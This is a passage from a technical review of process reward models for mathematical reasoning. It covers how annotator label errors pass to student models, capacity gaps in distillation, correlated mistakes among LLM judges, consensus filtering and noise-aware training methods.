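Finally, a student may have relevant ability of its own. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that a 1.5B mathematics specialist gained more from a large teacher's solutions than a general model of the same size did. They suspect that limited knowledge of the subject is part of the reason small models learn poorly from strong teachers. Their students were learning to solve problems, not to check solutions, but ThinkPRM-14B and the Qwen students fit the same pattern, since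 they also started from models trained for mathematics or reasoning.

These advantages alone do not explain why the Qwen students outscored their annotator. The student trained on the 860,000 raw labels could average out random mistakes and had started as a mathematics specialist, yet it scored 14.7 points below the annotator. The student trained on the 350,000 filtered solutions also benefited from reference answers and an independent method, yet it scored 14.9 points below. The advantages had a visible effect only with the larger filtered set, so the amount or kind of data seems to matter as much as any of them.

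### Long checks and single scores

Other students have scored below their annotators. Duan and colleagues trained ActPRM on labels from QwQ-32B, the successor to QwQ-32B-Preview. It scored 75.0 on ProcessBench, or 76.0 when training started from the released 7B Qwen PRM. QwQ-32B scored higher than every PRM in their comparison, including those with 72 billion parameters, and Duan and colleagues call its score a "high empirical upperbound" for the PRMs they train. The Qwen results show that an annotator's score isn't always an upper bound, but QwQ-32B is a much better judge than Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, so its student has fewer mistakes to improve on. ActPRM's labels also had no independent check.

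The student's design may limit it more than its training data does. A reasoning model can write thousands of tokens before it gives a verdict, redoing calculations and trying other approaches. A PRM that outputs a number has to reach the same verdict in one pass through its network, without writing out any intermediate steps. If an error becomes visible only after a long calculation, the PRM will miss it unless it can detect the error in that single pass.

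On Omni-MATH, the student trained on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's raw labels located the first error 14.3 points less often than its annotator but approved slightly more of the flawless solutions. This pattern is expected because most labelled steps in such data are correct, so a student that can't tell whether a step is wrong does best to give it a high score.

Students that write out their checks recover some of the loss. *GenPRM* reports that writing analyses and programs helped its student mainly by improving its detection of wrong steps. ThinkPRM-14B, which also writes out its checks, was trained on about 8,000 step labels. It beat a PRM with numerical output that was trained from the same 14B starting model on all 712,000 step labels in the researchers' copy of PRM800K. ThinkPRM-14B led by 8% on physics questions and 4.5% on programming problems, neither of which the two PRMs had trained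 on.

An early mistake in a reward model's written reasoning can affect what follows. The ThinkPRM paper reports that once the student had judged one step incorrect, it was more likely to reject later ones. This matters less to a user who needs only the first error than to one who needs a verdict on every step.

### When the annotator is too strong for the student

A small network may also lack the capacity to learn what a large one can. Chen and colleagues trained PRMs from seven Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and accuracy rose with size, quickly at first and then more slowly. The larger of Zhang and colleagues' released students scored 4.8 points higher than the smaller, which was a tenth of its size.

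Research on distillation describes a less intuitive problem called the capacity gap, in which a better teacher eventually produces a worse student. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured it with students and teachers of between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters. The students learned to predict the next token of ordinary English text by imitating the teacher's probabilities. The researchers then fitted a formula for the student's loss, its average prediction error on real text:

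L_S = L_T + M × (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ

M = L_T^(−c₀) × (1 + (L_T / (d₁ L₀))^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁)

Here L_S is the student's loss, L_T the teacher's loss, N the number of parameters in the student and D the number of tokens it trains on. L₀ is the loss the student would reach if it learned from the text without a teacher. The remaining letters are constants fitted to the experiments.

The first term, L_T, falls as the teacher improves. The rest of the formula measures how badly the student imitates the teacher, and it shrinks when the student is larger or trains for longer. But the factor M grows as the teacher improves, because a better teacher is harder to imitate. The improvement in L_T outweighs the growth in M for a capable student, but for a weaker one M eventually grows faster, and a better teacher then makes the student worse.

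The teacher's size and training data affect the result only through the teacher's loss. Busbridge and colleagues conclude that the gap between teacher and student is in learning capacity, and that size is only part of that capacity. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models*, found that the best teacher's size grows in proportion to the student's. Busbridge and colleagues treat this rule as a special case that holds when each teacher has trained on the most efficient amount of data for its size.

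The formula is a poor guide to how far a student can surpass its teacher. Every factor in its second term is positive, so it always predicts a higher loss for the student than for the teacher. In some of the experiments, however, the student did better than its teacher. The experiments also showed that a student with enough data of its own does at least as well learning directly from that data as from a teacher. For PRMs, the equivalent would be an unlimited supply of correct step labels, which nobody has.

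It isn't clear how much of this applies to step labels. A student trained on next-token probabilities has to imitate all of them at every position, and a better teacher makes finer distinctions. A first-error label gives only the position of a step, however elaborate the reasoning behind it, and a better annotator gets more of these positions right. But a better annotator also marks subtle errors that a small student can't distinguish from sound steps, and for that student these labels are no better than noise. The one direct comparison shows no sign of a capacity gap. In *ScalePRM*, the stronger of two annotators produced the better student whether it checked each solution once or 16 times.

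The gap is more likely to affect students that learn to write verifications, because they have to imitate long texts. Li and colleagues fine-tuned ten models on solutions to 7,500 MATH problems and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks. A 1.5B student averaged 27.0 after training on long reasoning by QwQ-32B-Preview and 34.2 after training on short solutions by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. A 32B student averaged 73.0 with the long reasoning and 59.3 with the short solutions. Teacher size mattered less. A 0.5B student did 3.5 points better with a 3B teacher than with a 72B one, but Qwen students of 3B or more did at least slightly better with the 72B teacher.

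Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, reran these experiments and also reported the students' scores before training. In most cases, training on the teacher's solutions had made the student worse, so comparisons between teachers often measured how much harm each had done.

Kajitsuka and colleagues also questioned the training data. Li and colleagues had kept only the problems that both teachers solved, which removes the hard problems that only the better teacher can solve. Kajitsuka and colleagues kept all of each teacher's correct solutions and chose reasoning tasks on which students had more to learn. They still saw signs of a capacity gap in eight of the eleven tasks where training helped when they compared teachers of different sizes, but in only two of ten when they compared long and short reasoning.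 When one teacher was much better at a task than the other, its students did better than the other's or about as well. Most of these results come from single runs on small test sets, so the counts are rough.

In their filtering experiment, discarding problems that only one teacher solved made students worse, but every discarded solution had a correct answer, so the filter could only remove useful data. The result therefore doesn't show that consensus filtering hurts when some labels are wrong. In that case, whether it helps depends on how many wrong labels it removes for each good label it loses.

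The more useful lesson for PRM developers is to test the student as a judge before training it. The ThinkPRM team did this, and the results show that their student was already a better judge than its annotator. Zhang and colleagues report a judging score for the untrained 72B specialist but not for the untrained 7B one.

Some recent work changes the teacher instead of choosing a different one. *TeacherGRPO* (2026) adds a training phase that adapts the teacher to a small student before distillation. It tests this on question answering, with teachers 3.7 and 6 times the size of their students. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (Zhan, Jing and colleagues, 2026) also adjusts the teacher, and reports that students perform better on mathematics and other tasks.

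They do so partly because teachers can be unreliable guides to a student's reasoning. When they compared a student's right and wrong solutions to the same mathematics problem, the teacher assigned the wrong one a higher probability for between 22% and 39% of problems, and larger teachers were only slightly better. These probabilities measure how likely the teacher was to write each solution. A teacher asked to check both solutions may still judge them correctly, which is a reason to train PRMs on explicit verdicts.

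Adapting an annotator to its student could make written verifications easier to learn, but it could also make the verdicts less accurate. A developer who tried it would need to audit the labels again.

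## Theory and noise tests of how label errors pass to the student

A student trained on imperfect labels can be more accurate than the labels, about as accurate, or less accurate. The outcome depends on both the annotator's error rate and whether the mistakes follow a pattern that the student can recognise.

### What the student's scores converge to

Take one kind of step, meaning a group of steps that the student can't tell apart. Let h be the true chance that a step of this kind is correct. Let a be the false-alarm rate, the share of correct steps that the annotator labels wrong, and b the missed-error rate, the share of wrong steps that it labels correct. A step can get the label "correct" in two ways. Either it is correct and the annotator raises no false alarm, which has probability h(1 − a), or it is wrong and the annotator misses the error, which has probability (1 − h)b. The total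 is

p = h(1 − a) + (1 − h)b = b + h(1 − a − b)

With enough data, cross-entropy training brings the student's score for this kind of step to p, and not h.

If the student can separate correct steps from wrong ones, every kind of step has an h of either 1 or 0, so correct steps score 1 − a and wrong steps score b. With a threshold of 0.5, the student adopts the verdict the annotator gives more often for each kind of step, so all its verdicts are right as long as a and b are both below one half for every kind. Suppose a is 0.1 and b is 0.4. The annotator misses 40% of the errors, but the student scores correct steps at 0.9 and wrong ones at 0.4, so it catches every error. If b rises to 0.6, the student scores wrong steps at 0.6 and approves all of them, including the 40% that the annotator caught.

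Many kinds of step are a mixture of correct and wrong ones, because the student lacks the knowledge to separate them. The sensible rule is then to approve a step if h is above one half. A student trained on noisy labels approves it if p is above one half, which (when a + b is less than 1) means

h > (½ − b) / (1 − a − b)

If the two error rates are equal, the cut-off stays at one half. If the annotator is lenient, with a at 0.1 and b at 0.4, the cut-off drops to 0.2, so the student is lenient too and approves steps with up to an 80% chance of being wrong. A developer who knows both rates can correct for this by moving the threshold on the student's score to (1 − a + b)/2, which is 0.65 in this example.

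Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores. If a and b are the same for all steps and add up to less than 1, a higher h always gives a higher p, so the order stays the same. But error rates usually vary between kinds of step, and this can reverse the order. For example, if the annotator misses one kind of wrong step 60% of the time, those steps score 0.6, while correct steps of a kind that it faults half the time score only 0.5.

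These results assume unlimited data. With limited data, even errors that would eventually cancel out make training less efficient. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, analyse a simplified student that learns from labels flipped at random with probability η. For a student that already has the ideal weights, the average squared size of the gradient, which determines how far one example moves the weights, is

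E‖g‖² = [(1 − 4η) q(1 − q) + η] ‖φ‖²

where q is the true chance that the step is correct and φ is the network's internal representation of it. With clean labels (η = 0), a step whose correctness is certain produces no update, and the largest updates come from uncertain steps. With 10% of labels flipped, the certain steps also push the weights around. At 25%, the term with q disappears, and the size of an update no longer depends on how uncertain the step is. Li and colleagues point out that real label noise varies from step to step, so the constant rate is an approximation.

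Li and colleagues use this analysis to explain why adding training data helped their PRM so little. Their training set has 565,000 solutions to problems with images, labelled by Monte Carlo continuations. A PRM trained on a random quarter of it was only moderately worse than one trained on all of it, which suggests that noise in the updates was a bigger limit than the amount of data. They could match the full set with a tenth of the solutions by choosing ones that contained both right and wrong steps and whose "correct" steps had high success rates. Noise could also explain why Zhang and colleagues' students gained nothing when their Monte Carlo data more than tripled.

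### Two annotators with the same accuracy

Suppose a fifth of the steps in a training set draw an unjustified general conclusion from one example. Annotator A mislabels each step with 20% probability, regardless of its content. Annotator B approves all the unjustified generalisations and labels everything else correctly. Both annotators are 80% accurate.

| | Annotator A | Annotator B |
|---|---|---|
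| Labels that are correct | 80% | 80% |
| Labels that stay the same in a second run | 68% | 100% |
| Student's verdicts that are correct, with enough data | 100% | 80% |

A's student gives correct steps a score of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.2, so all its verdicts are right. B's student learns to accept generalising from one example, and more data only makes it more confident. Measuring overall accuracy wouldn't distinguish the two annotators, and measuring consistency would favour B. Taking the majority label from 15 runs would reduce A's error rate to under 1% but leave B's unchanged. The labels in *ScalePRM* seem to contain both types of mistake, since voting removed only some of the mistakes.

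The student can also be worse than its annotator. Suppose the annotator approves 60% of the unjustified generalisations and labels all other steps correctly. It is then 88% accurate, but its student approves all the generalisations and is only 80% accurate. If the annotator approves 40% of them instead, its accuracy rises to 92% and the student's to 100%. A modest improvement in the annotator can therefore greatly improve the student if it brings the error rate on some kind of step below one half. This is a reason to break down audits by type of error. GPT-5.5 without extended thinking missed 43% of computation errors on LSR-Ben, but it could still miss more than half of the errors in long multiplications, for example.

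What counts as a "kind" of step depends on the student. A language model that always picks its most likely output gives the same step the same label every time, so its mistakes are random only relative to what the student can represent. For example, an annotator might misread certain long numbers because of how its tokenizer splits them. A student that can't detect which numbers cause trouble finds no pattern in the mislabelled long multiplications and averages the mistakes out, but one that can detect them may learn to make the same mistakes.

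A more capable student could therefore copy more of its annotator's errors, even though it is better at recognising errors on its own. The risk is probably greatest when the student and the annotator start from the same network, since they represent steps in the same way. Training on written verification may increase the risk, because it exposes the student to the faulty reasoning behind a wrong verdict.

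Human labels can have the same problem. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that stressful working conditions could shift many raters' judgments in the same direction, so collecting more labels would not remove the shift. They propose tests of this hypothesis but have no results yet.

### When two labellers agree

Consensus filtering can remove some mistakes that training would not average out. Suppose one labeller is wrong about 25% of steps and the other about 30%, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right on 0.75 × 0.70 = 52.5% of steps and both are wrong on 0.25 × 0.30 = 7.5%. They agree on the sum of these, 60% of steps, and the error rate among the labels they agree on is

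0.075 / 0.60 = 12.5%

The filter halves the better labeller's error rate at the cost of 40% of the data.

First-error labels do better, because two labellers who are both wrong may name different steps. If the wrong answers were spread evenly over five positions, the two would pick the same wrong step in only 1.5% of solutions, and the error rate after filtering would be about 3%. In practice the wrong answers are probably less spread out. *SCAN* found that Monte Carlo labels often miss the true position by only a step or two, and a judge that also narrowly misses it could pick the same step.

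The calculation changes if the labellers tend to be wrong about the same steps. Let ρ be the correlation between their errors, and e₁ and e₂ their error rates. The chance that both are wrong is

e₁e₂ + ρ √[e₁(1 − e₁) e₂(1 − e₂)]

The table shows what this does to the labellers with error rates of 25% and 30%.

| Correlation of errors | Labels kept | Errors among the labels kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 12.5% |
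| 0.07 | 63% | 14.2% |
| 0.21 | 68% | 17.1% |
| 0.56 | 82% | 22.6% |

As the correlation between the labellers' errors rises, more labels pass the filter and more of them are wrong. In the extreme case, where the second labeller repeats every mistake of the first and adds a few of its own, the filter keeps 95% of the labels and 26.3% of those are wrong, which is worse than using the first labeller alone. High agreement is therefore weak evidence of good labels unless the developer knows how independent the labellers are.

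### How similar different models' mistakes are

The correlations above 0 in the table come from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), in which language models chose the better of two responses. Ten judges built from five small open-weight models had an average error correlation of 0.21. For GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, the average was 0.56, and these three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Using models from different companies didn't help much. Frontier judges from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three Gemini models.

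The three frontier judges were right about 92% of the time. If two labellers each had that accuracy and made independent errors, keeping only the labels they agreed on would reduce the error rate from 8% to about 0.7%. If their errors had a correlation of 0.56, the error rate would be about 5%.

A second labeller needs to be accurate as well as different from the first. The lowest correlation, 0.07, was between frontier judges and small open-weight ones, but the small judges were wrong about a third of the time. Pairing one of them with a frontier judge would leave an error rate of about 5.5% and keep only 65% of the labels, whereas two frontier judges would keep 94%. Hossain and colleagues found something similar with voting. A majority of the three frontier judges was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a mixed panel of eleven judges.

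Some of the measured correlation may come from errors in the benchmark. When a reference answer is wrong, every judge that chooses the better response is marked wrong, so the judges appear to share an error. By a rough calculation, wrong reference answers on 2% of items would by themselves produce a correlation of about 0.2 between otherwise independent judges that score 92%, which is a sizeable part of the measured 0.56. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the reference answers at random, and the correlation barely changed. But they ran this test on the open-weight judges, which make so many mistakes of their own that a few wrong reference answers matter less.

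Other studies have found shared mistakes with different measures. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from the fact that two accurate models will agree often by chance. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate are both right or both wrong on 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of questions. An existing measure called error consistency subtracts this chance agreement:

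k = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models were both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, k would be 0.5. Goel and colleagues' own measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence. By this measure, models' mistakes have become more similar as models have become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise finds more shared errors among accurate models, and among models from the same developer or with the same base architecture.

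Goel and colleagues also found that judges are more lenient towards models that resemble them. Without an answer key, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 67% of answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). The pattern held for all nine judges after the team controlled for accuracy. Many PRM developers use an annotator from the same family as the policy, as Zhang and colleagues did with Qwen models. The result suggests that such an annotator will miss more errors than one of similar ability from another family.

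For first-error labels, it also matters whether two mistaken models give the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. If two labellers who both misplace an error named the same step 87% of the time, 11% of the labels kept by the filter in the example with error rates of 25% and 30% would be wrong, rather than 3%. The comparison is imperfect because the wrong options in multiple-choice questions are designed to be tempting.

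Larger panels don't solve the problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, and estimated that they provide about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different type of judge. It lists literal reading, unstated conventions and disagreement among the human raters as possible reasons, but its data aren't enough to distinguish between them.

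None of these studies measured step labels. Monte Carlo labelling and a judge should share fewer mistakes than two judges. Some overlap is still likely, because both methods can flag correct steps on hard problems. Developers who use consensus filtering could measure the overlap by running both methods on ProcessBench and comparing the results with the human labels.

### Adding errors to clean labels

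Researchers can test the theory by making some reliable labels wrong and training a student on the result. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) did this with a PRM that learns from labels indicating only whether a whole solution contains an error. They started with 30,000 human-labelled solutions from PRM800K, half of them flawless. They replaced some of the flawless solutions with flawed ones, kept the label "correct", and trained a four-billion-parameter student on each version of the data. The table gives each student's F1 on ProcessBench.

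| Flawless solutions replaced | Wrong labels in the whole set | F1 on GSM8K | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 78.08 | 64.31 |
| 5% | 2.5% | 72.77 | 62.43 |
| 10% | 5% | 76.42 | 62.42 |
| 15% | 7.5% | 74.61 | 62.81 |
| 20% | 10% | 73.81 | 61.95 |

Replacing 20% of the flawless solutions lowered the student's score by 2.4 points on average. Most of that drop occurred by 5%, and the score hardly changed from there to 20%. On grade-school problems (GSM8K), the score rose by 3.7 points when the noise doubled from 5% to 10%, so chance differences between training runs seem to be about as large as the effect. The experiment shows that the student tolerates this amount of noise, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how much the noise lowers the score.

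The theory predicts this result. At the highest noise level, 3,000 of about 18,000 flawed solutions have the label "correct", so the missed-error rate is about 17% and the false-alarm rate is zero. Both are far below one half. Replacing all 15,000 flawless solutions would raise the missed-error rate only to one half, so this design cannot test higher rates.

An annotator's own errors are likely to do more damage than the same number of injected ones. Jia and colleagues presumably drew the flawed solutions without regard to the type of error, so the missed-error rate is about 17% for every type. A real annotator with the same overall rate might catch nearly all arithmetic slips but miss most unsupported claims, and its student would then learn to accept such claims. Real annotators also raise false alarms, which this test did not include. The test also leaves out cases where the annotator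 places an error at the wrong step, because its labels cover whole solutions. Such misplacements were common even for GPT-5 on Hard2Verify.

A more informative test would relabel the solutions in PRM800K with an annotator and count its errors against the human labels. One student would train on the annotator's labels, and another on the human labels with the same number of random errors added. The difference in the students' performance would show how much harm comes from the pattern of the annotator's errors rather than their number.

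### A mathematical bound on the student's error

The most ambitious theoretical treatment is by Rahman and Alsharari (2026), in *VeriBound*, who derive an upper limit on a PRM's error on new tasks. They wrote it for PRMs trained on labels from formal checkers, to explain why FoVer's training on formal logic helped with ordinary mathematics and other reasoning. The same formula could apply to labels from a language model. It is a PAC-Bayesian bound, a guarantee that holds with a chosen probability for a whole distribution of possible trained models:

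R_test ≤ R_train + Δ + D + 2DL + √[(KL + log(4√m / δ)) / 2m] + 2ℜ

R_test is the average error on the new task, and R_train is the average disagreement with the training labels. Δ is the probability that a training label is wrong, although the paper calls it the "formal verification accuracy". D measures how different the training steps are from the test steps, from 0 to 1, and L limits how sharply the PRM's score can change between similar steps. The last two terms arise because the training sample is finite. They depend on the number of labelled steps (m), how far training moved the model from its starting point (KL), the accepted risk that the guarantee fails (δ), and the flexibility of the model (ℜ).

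More training data shrinks only the last two terms, so label errors and the change of task limit how low the bound can go. Each additional percentage point of wrong labels raises the bound by one percentage point.

The bound treats all label errors alike, so of the two students trained on labels with 80% accuracy, it gives the more accurate one the worse guarantee. Annotator B's student agrees with all of its training labels, so R_train is 0 and the bound (ignoring the other terms) is 0 + 0.2 = 0.2, exactly the student's true error. Annotator A's student has learned the truth, so it disagrees with the 20% of labels that are wrong. Its bound is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, although its true error is zero. The bound is still valid because it is only an upper limit on the error, but it doesn't help in choosing between annotators.

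The term for a change of task, D, has a bigger problem. D is the total variation distance, the largest possible difference between the probabilities that the two sets of steps assign to the same event. If all training steps are in formal notation and all test steps are in English, the event "this step is in formal notation" has a probability of 1 in one set and 0 in the other, so D is 1. The upper bound on the error rate is then above 100%, so it holds for any model and can't explain the transfer from formal logic that motivated it. The bound could be more informative for smaller changes, such as moving from one mathematics competition to another.

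The proof also rests on assumptions that PRM training doesn't meet. It requires a loss between 0 and 1, but cross-entropy has no upper limit, so the bound would apply to the rate of wrong verdicts and not to the loss that training minimises. It treats labelled steps as independent, although steps from the same solution depend on each other. The paper also assumes that similar steps get similar labels, but changing one digit can make a correct step wrong.

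Rahman and Alsharari report experiments that match the theory closely, but their figures conflict. One row of results gives the PRM an error of 0.082 and an accuracy of 78.6%, which would mean an error of 0.214. The second error exceeds that row's bound of 0.168. Their definition of best-of-N is also inconsistent, because the PRM's score is the probability that a step is wrong, but the rule selects the solution with the highest total. The formula is useful for seeing which quantities matter, but the experiments give it little support.

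### Training methods that allow for wrong labels

Noise-aware training is meant to limit the damage from wrong labels without collecting better ones. The two main examples for PRMs both deal with Monte Carlo labels, whose errors have known causes.

*SCAN* makes two changes to the labels. Because Monte Carlo labelling often places the first error slightly too late, *SCAN* uses soft labels for the two steps before the marked error, so that the student doesn't learn to treat them as certainly correct. It also divides a step's success rate by the model's success rate on the whole problem:

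label = min(success rate from this step / success rate on the problem, 1)

If the model solves a problem 75% of the time and succeeds in three of eight continuations from a step, the label is 0.375 / 0.75 = 0.5. Dividing by the solve rate adjusts for a weak model often failing even from a correct step.

A student trained on 197,000 solutions labelled in this way scored 59.1 on ProcessBench. Without the changes to the labels, the student soon began to fit the noise and stopped improving. The 39.2-point gain highlighted in the paper is measured from the same model's score as a prompted judge before any PRM training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the noise handling. The benefit seems to depend on the data. When Jia and colleagues applied the method to the Math-Shepherd solutions, it raised a seven-billion-parameter student's score from 27.8 to only 29.1, and a three-billion-parameter student's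 from 21.8 to 25.9.

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, use a method with two stages. In the first, a language model reads the continuations that reached the right answer and looks for ones that did so by correcting the step in question. Those continuations no longer count as successes. In the second, the team trains a PRM on the corrected labels and has it score every training step. If the score r differs from the label y by more than a threshold, the score replaces the label:

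new y = r if |r − y| > threshold, otherwise y

The team then retrains the PRM and repeats the process, lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.2 and then 0.1. With 128,000 solutions, the student scored 30.4 when trained on the original labels, 44.3 after the first stage and 57.4 after the second.

The second stage assumes that when the PRM strongly disagrees with a label, the label is usually wrong. This is reasonable for random errors. Suppose the annotator approves 20% of wrong steps of a certain kind, so the PRM scores all of them at 0.2. The labels of 1 differ from this score by 0.8, so the method replaces them with 0.2. It leaves the labels of 0 unchanged. The average label for these steps falls from 0.2 to 0.04, much closer to the correct value of 0.

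Suppose the annotator approves 90% of such steps. The PRM scores them at 0.9, and the labels furthest from that score are the 10% that are correct, which are zeros. The method replaces those zeros with 0.9, which raises the average label from 0.9 to 0.99 and removes almost all the evidence that these steps are wrong. If the annotator approves every step of this kind, the PRM's scores match all the labels and the method changes nothing.

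Xie and colleagues' results suggest that relabelling has this limit. The second stage is meant to fix the false alarms that Monte Carlo labelling raises on hard problems. The table shows how often, on OlympiadBench, their students found the first error in flawed solutions and how often they approved error-free ones.

| Training labels | Found | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 12.6% | 60.1% |
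| After the first stage | 22.5% | 61.2% |
| After the second stage | 35.8% | 60.5% |

The students found many more errors, but they still marked errors in about 40% of the error-free solutions. On Omni-MATH, they approved 61.9% of error-free solutions, up from 54.6%, so the second stage may have helped somewhat there. *SCAN*'s best student approved 47.8% of error-free solutions on OlympiadBench and 53.1% on Omni-MATH, so false alarms on hard problems were common with that method too.

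The first stage can handle a systematic error because it uses the text of the continuations, which the original labels did not take into account. *SCAN*'s adjustment similarly uses the model's success rate on the problem. A judge's verdicts can't be corrected this way, because no simple quantity predicts when a judge will overlook an unsupported claim. For labels from a stronger model, noise-aware training would probably help with inconsistent verdicts but do little about errors the judge consistently misses.

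Correcting a blind spot takes outside information, such as a small set of human labels. Hossain and colleagues recommend using trusted examples to estimate how accurate judges are and which mistakes they share. A developer who has measured a and b for some kind of step can also solve the earlier equation for the true chance that such a step is correct:

h = (p − b) / (1 − a − b)

If the annotator approves 65% of these steps, with a at 0.1 and b at 0.4, the true chance is 0.25 / 0.5, or 50%. The correction works only for kinds of error that someone has thought to check for, and it becomes unstable as a + b approaches 1. Detecting a blind spot takes less data. If an annotator misses 60 out of 100 errors of one kind, its missed-error rate is two standard errors above one half.

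## Trained reward models in use

A developer who finds a blind spot in a PRM needs to know what caused it, because a better annotator will fix only the faults that came from the labels. Researchers have published much more on how well PRMs work in use than on what causes their mistakes.

### Tracing errors to the annotator

No published study seems to have compared a student PRM's step errors with its annotator's, solution by solution. Overall accuracies don't determine how often both fail on the same solution. On Omni-MATH, the annotator that Zhang and colleagues used failed to locate the first error in 63.4% of flawed solutions, and the student trained on its raw labels failed in 77.7%. Given those rates, both could have failed on anywhere from 41.1% to 63.4% of the solutions. If their failures were independent, both would have failed on about 49%.

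Even a large overlap would be weak evidence of copying, since a subtle error is hard for every model. A proper test needs a control, meaning another student that starts from the same network and trains on the same solutions with human labels:

inherited share = P(student wrong | annotator wrong) − P(control wrong | annotator wrong)

If the student failed on 85% of the solutions its annotator mislabeled and the control failed on 70%, the annotator's labels would account for the 15-point difference.

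A rough version of this test is already possible. Zeng and colleagues released VersaPRM with its data and code, and its annotator is an open-weight model. They trained VersaPRM from an earlier PRM, and that PRM could serve as an imperfect control because it was trained only on human labels. LSR-Ben, the benchmark of science and logic problems, has human step labels for the comparison.

The closest evidence comes from models other than PRMs. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) tried to identify a student model's teacher from the text the student wrote. Shared word sequences did not reliably identify the teacher, but students did copy their teachers' preferred part-of-speech patterns. A PRM that outputs only numbers has no such patterns to examine, though one that writes verifications might show its teacher's.

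Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, studied judges that compare whole responses. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained a separate student on each set of answers. The three teachers then judged the students against one another. For each student, the team calculated how much its own teacher favoured it:

leakage = (W_own − W_avg) / W_avg

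W_own is the student's win rate when its own teacher judges, and W_avg is its average win rate over the two teachers in the comparison. The published score is (W_own − W_avg) / W_avg, averaged over the two students. For Mistral-7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini, it was 23.6%. If the students were equally good, each would have won about 62% of the time when its own teacher judged and 38% when the other did. Students of GPT-4o and Llama showed almost no effect.

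In a variant of the experiment closer to PRM training, the teacher only chose the better of two responses to each prompt, and the student trained on those choices. Leakage fell to 5.2%. A teacher's choices therefore seem to pass on less of its character than its text does, and students that learn written verification may pick up more from their annotators than students that learn labels. However, the students were policies, so the result is only suggestive for PRMs.

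Much of the leakage came from style. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the responses to remove their style, the leakage score for the GPT–Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0% (with a newer Gemini model as judge). The teachers could not recognise their own students' writing, but a small classifier correctly identified which of the three students had written a response 82.4% of the time.

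### Flaws from the training data and the base model

Research on preference reward models, which score whole responses for how much people would like them, has traced some biases to the training data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined four reward models trained on the same collection of preferences. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one response had list formatting, people had picked it 65.5% of the time. The paper then tested the models on pairs that a language model had created to differ mainly in one feature. When that feature was list formatting, the models preferred the list 89.5% of the time, amplifying the tendency in their training data.

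People also liked the lists in these pairs, so that preference is not clearly a mistake. Jargon is a better example of a mistake. People had chosen the response with more jargon in 54.4% of the relevant training pairs, but on the new pairs, the reward models disagreed with the human majority about jargon more than half the time. Across five features, including length and vagueness, the models' choices had an average correlation of +0.36 with the feature, and people's choices had an average correlation of −0.12.

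These correlations don't prove that the training data caused the biases. But when Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the models further on pairs in which the biased response was marked as worse, disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The equivalent for a PRM would be further training on steps that contain one known kind of missed error, each labelled as incorrect.

Some flaws in a reward model come from the pretrained language model it is built on rather than from its training labels. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten leading reward models built on Llama or Gemma, two families of open-weight language models. They had each reward model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Llama gave relatively high scores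 to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while models built on Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love". In one pair of models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data, the Llama model still ranked variants of "Freedom" first, while the Gemma model ranked variants of "Love" first.

The same difference appeared in the word probabilities of the Llama and Gemma models before anyone turned them into reward models. Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models from both families with identical data and settings, and found the difference "surprisingly durable" as they added data.

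A PRM judges correctness, so values have less influence on its scores, but its base model still matters. Zeng and colleagues trained two versions of VersaPRM on the same multi-subject labels, one from a Llama model and one from a Qwen mathematics model. The Qwen version did worse, which they attribute to its limited knowledge outside mathematics.

Many developers take the annotator and the student from the same model family, which also makes it harder to trace the student's weaknesses to their source. Zhang and colleagues used Qwen models for both. If both models overlook the same kind of error, the student may have learned this from the labels, or both may have had the weakness since pretraining. Changing the annotator would help only if the weakness came from the labels.

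### Choosing among solutions

Zhang and colleagues sampled solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and manually checked the steps of those with correct answers to find out how often best-of-N rewards a right answer that rests on bad reasoning. They found a flawed step in 5.1% of these solutions for GSM8K, 11.9% for MATH, 27.4% for OlympiadBench and 43.4% for Omni-MATH.

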